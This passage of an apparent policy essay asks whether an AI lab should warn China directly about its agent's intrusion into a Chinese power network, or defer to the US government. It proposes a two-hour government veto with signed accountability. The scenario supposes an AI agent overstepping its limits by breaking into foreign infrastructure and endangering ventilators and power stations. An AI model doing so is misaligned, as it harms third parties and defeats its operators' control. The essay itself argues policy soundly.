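The lab knows what its agent did, but not what else is happening in the same network. Suppose American intelligence already had secret access to the Chinese power company. If the lab called to report its agent's intrusion honestly, Chinese engineers would search the network and might also find the intelligence operation. They would then have proof of a real American operation after an American company had promised them it was all an accident, and the call could cause the crisis the lab was trying to prevent.

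The government may know things a lab does not, such as that Chinese forces are on alert or that a senior official is about to call his counterpart. It can combine accounts from several labs, which might contradict each other if they called separately. Unlike a company, it answers to voters for the consequences. A company may also have rivals in the country it is calling. A lab cannot be sure that its first reading of the logs is right, and a mistaken warning to a nuclear power is very hard to take back.

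The 2015 directive also supports this side, because it allows agencies to withhold a warning that would endanger their own people, sources or operations. Officials make that choice, and they can see dangers that an engineer in San Francisco cannot.

These are strong reasons to let the government speak first, but much weaker reasons for nobody to speak. A secret operation can justify leaving details out of a message, or having a diplomat deliver it. It could justify letting patients die only in the rarest cases, and nobody outside the government could check whether a given case was one of them. An unlimited veto also looks unsafe after the events of February, when officials issued a sweeping order on social media before their own deadline. A judge found that they had acted out of anger at criticism.

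A government veto over a lab's warning would be easier to defend if it had a time limit and an official responsible for it. The lab would call Washington first, and officials would have perhaps two hours to send the warning themselves or order the lab to stay silent, in writing and signed by someone senior enough to take the blame. If they did neither, the lab could send the bare facts. If a ventilator or power station was about to fail, the lab would immediately tell its operators how to disconnect the agent, while also calling Washington.
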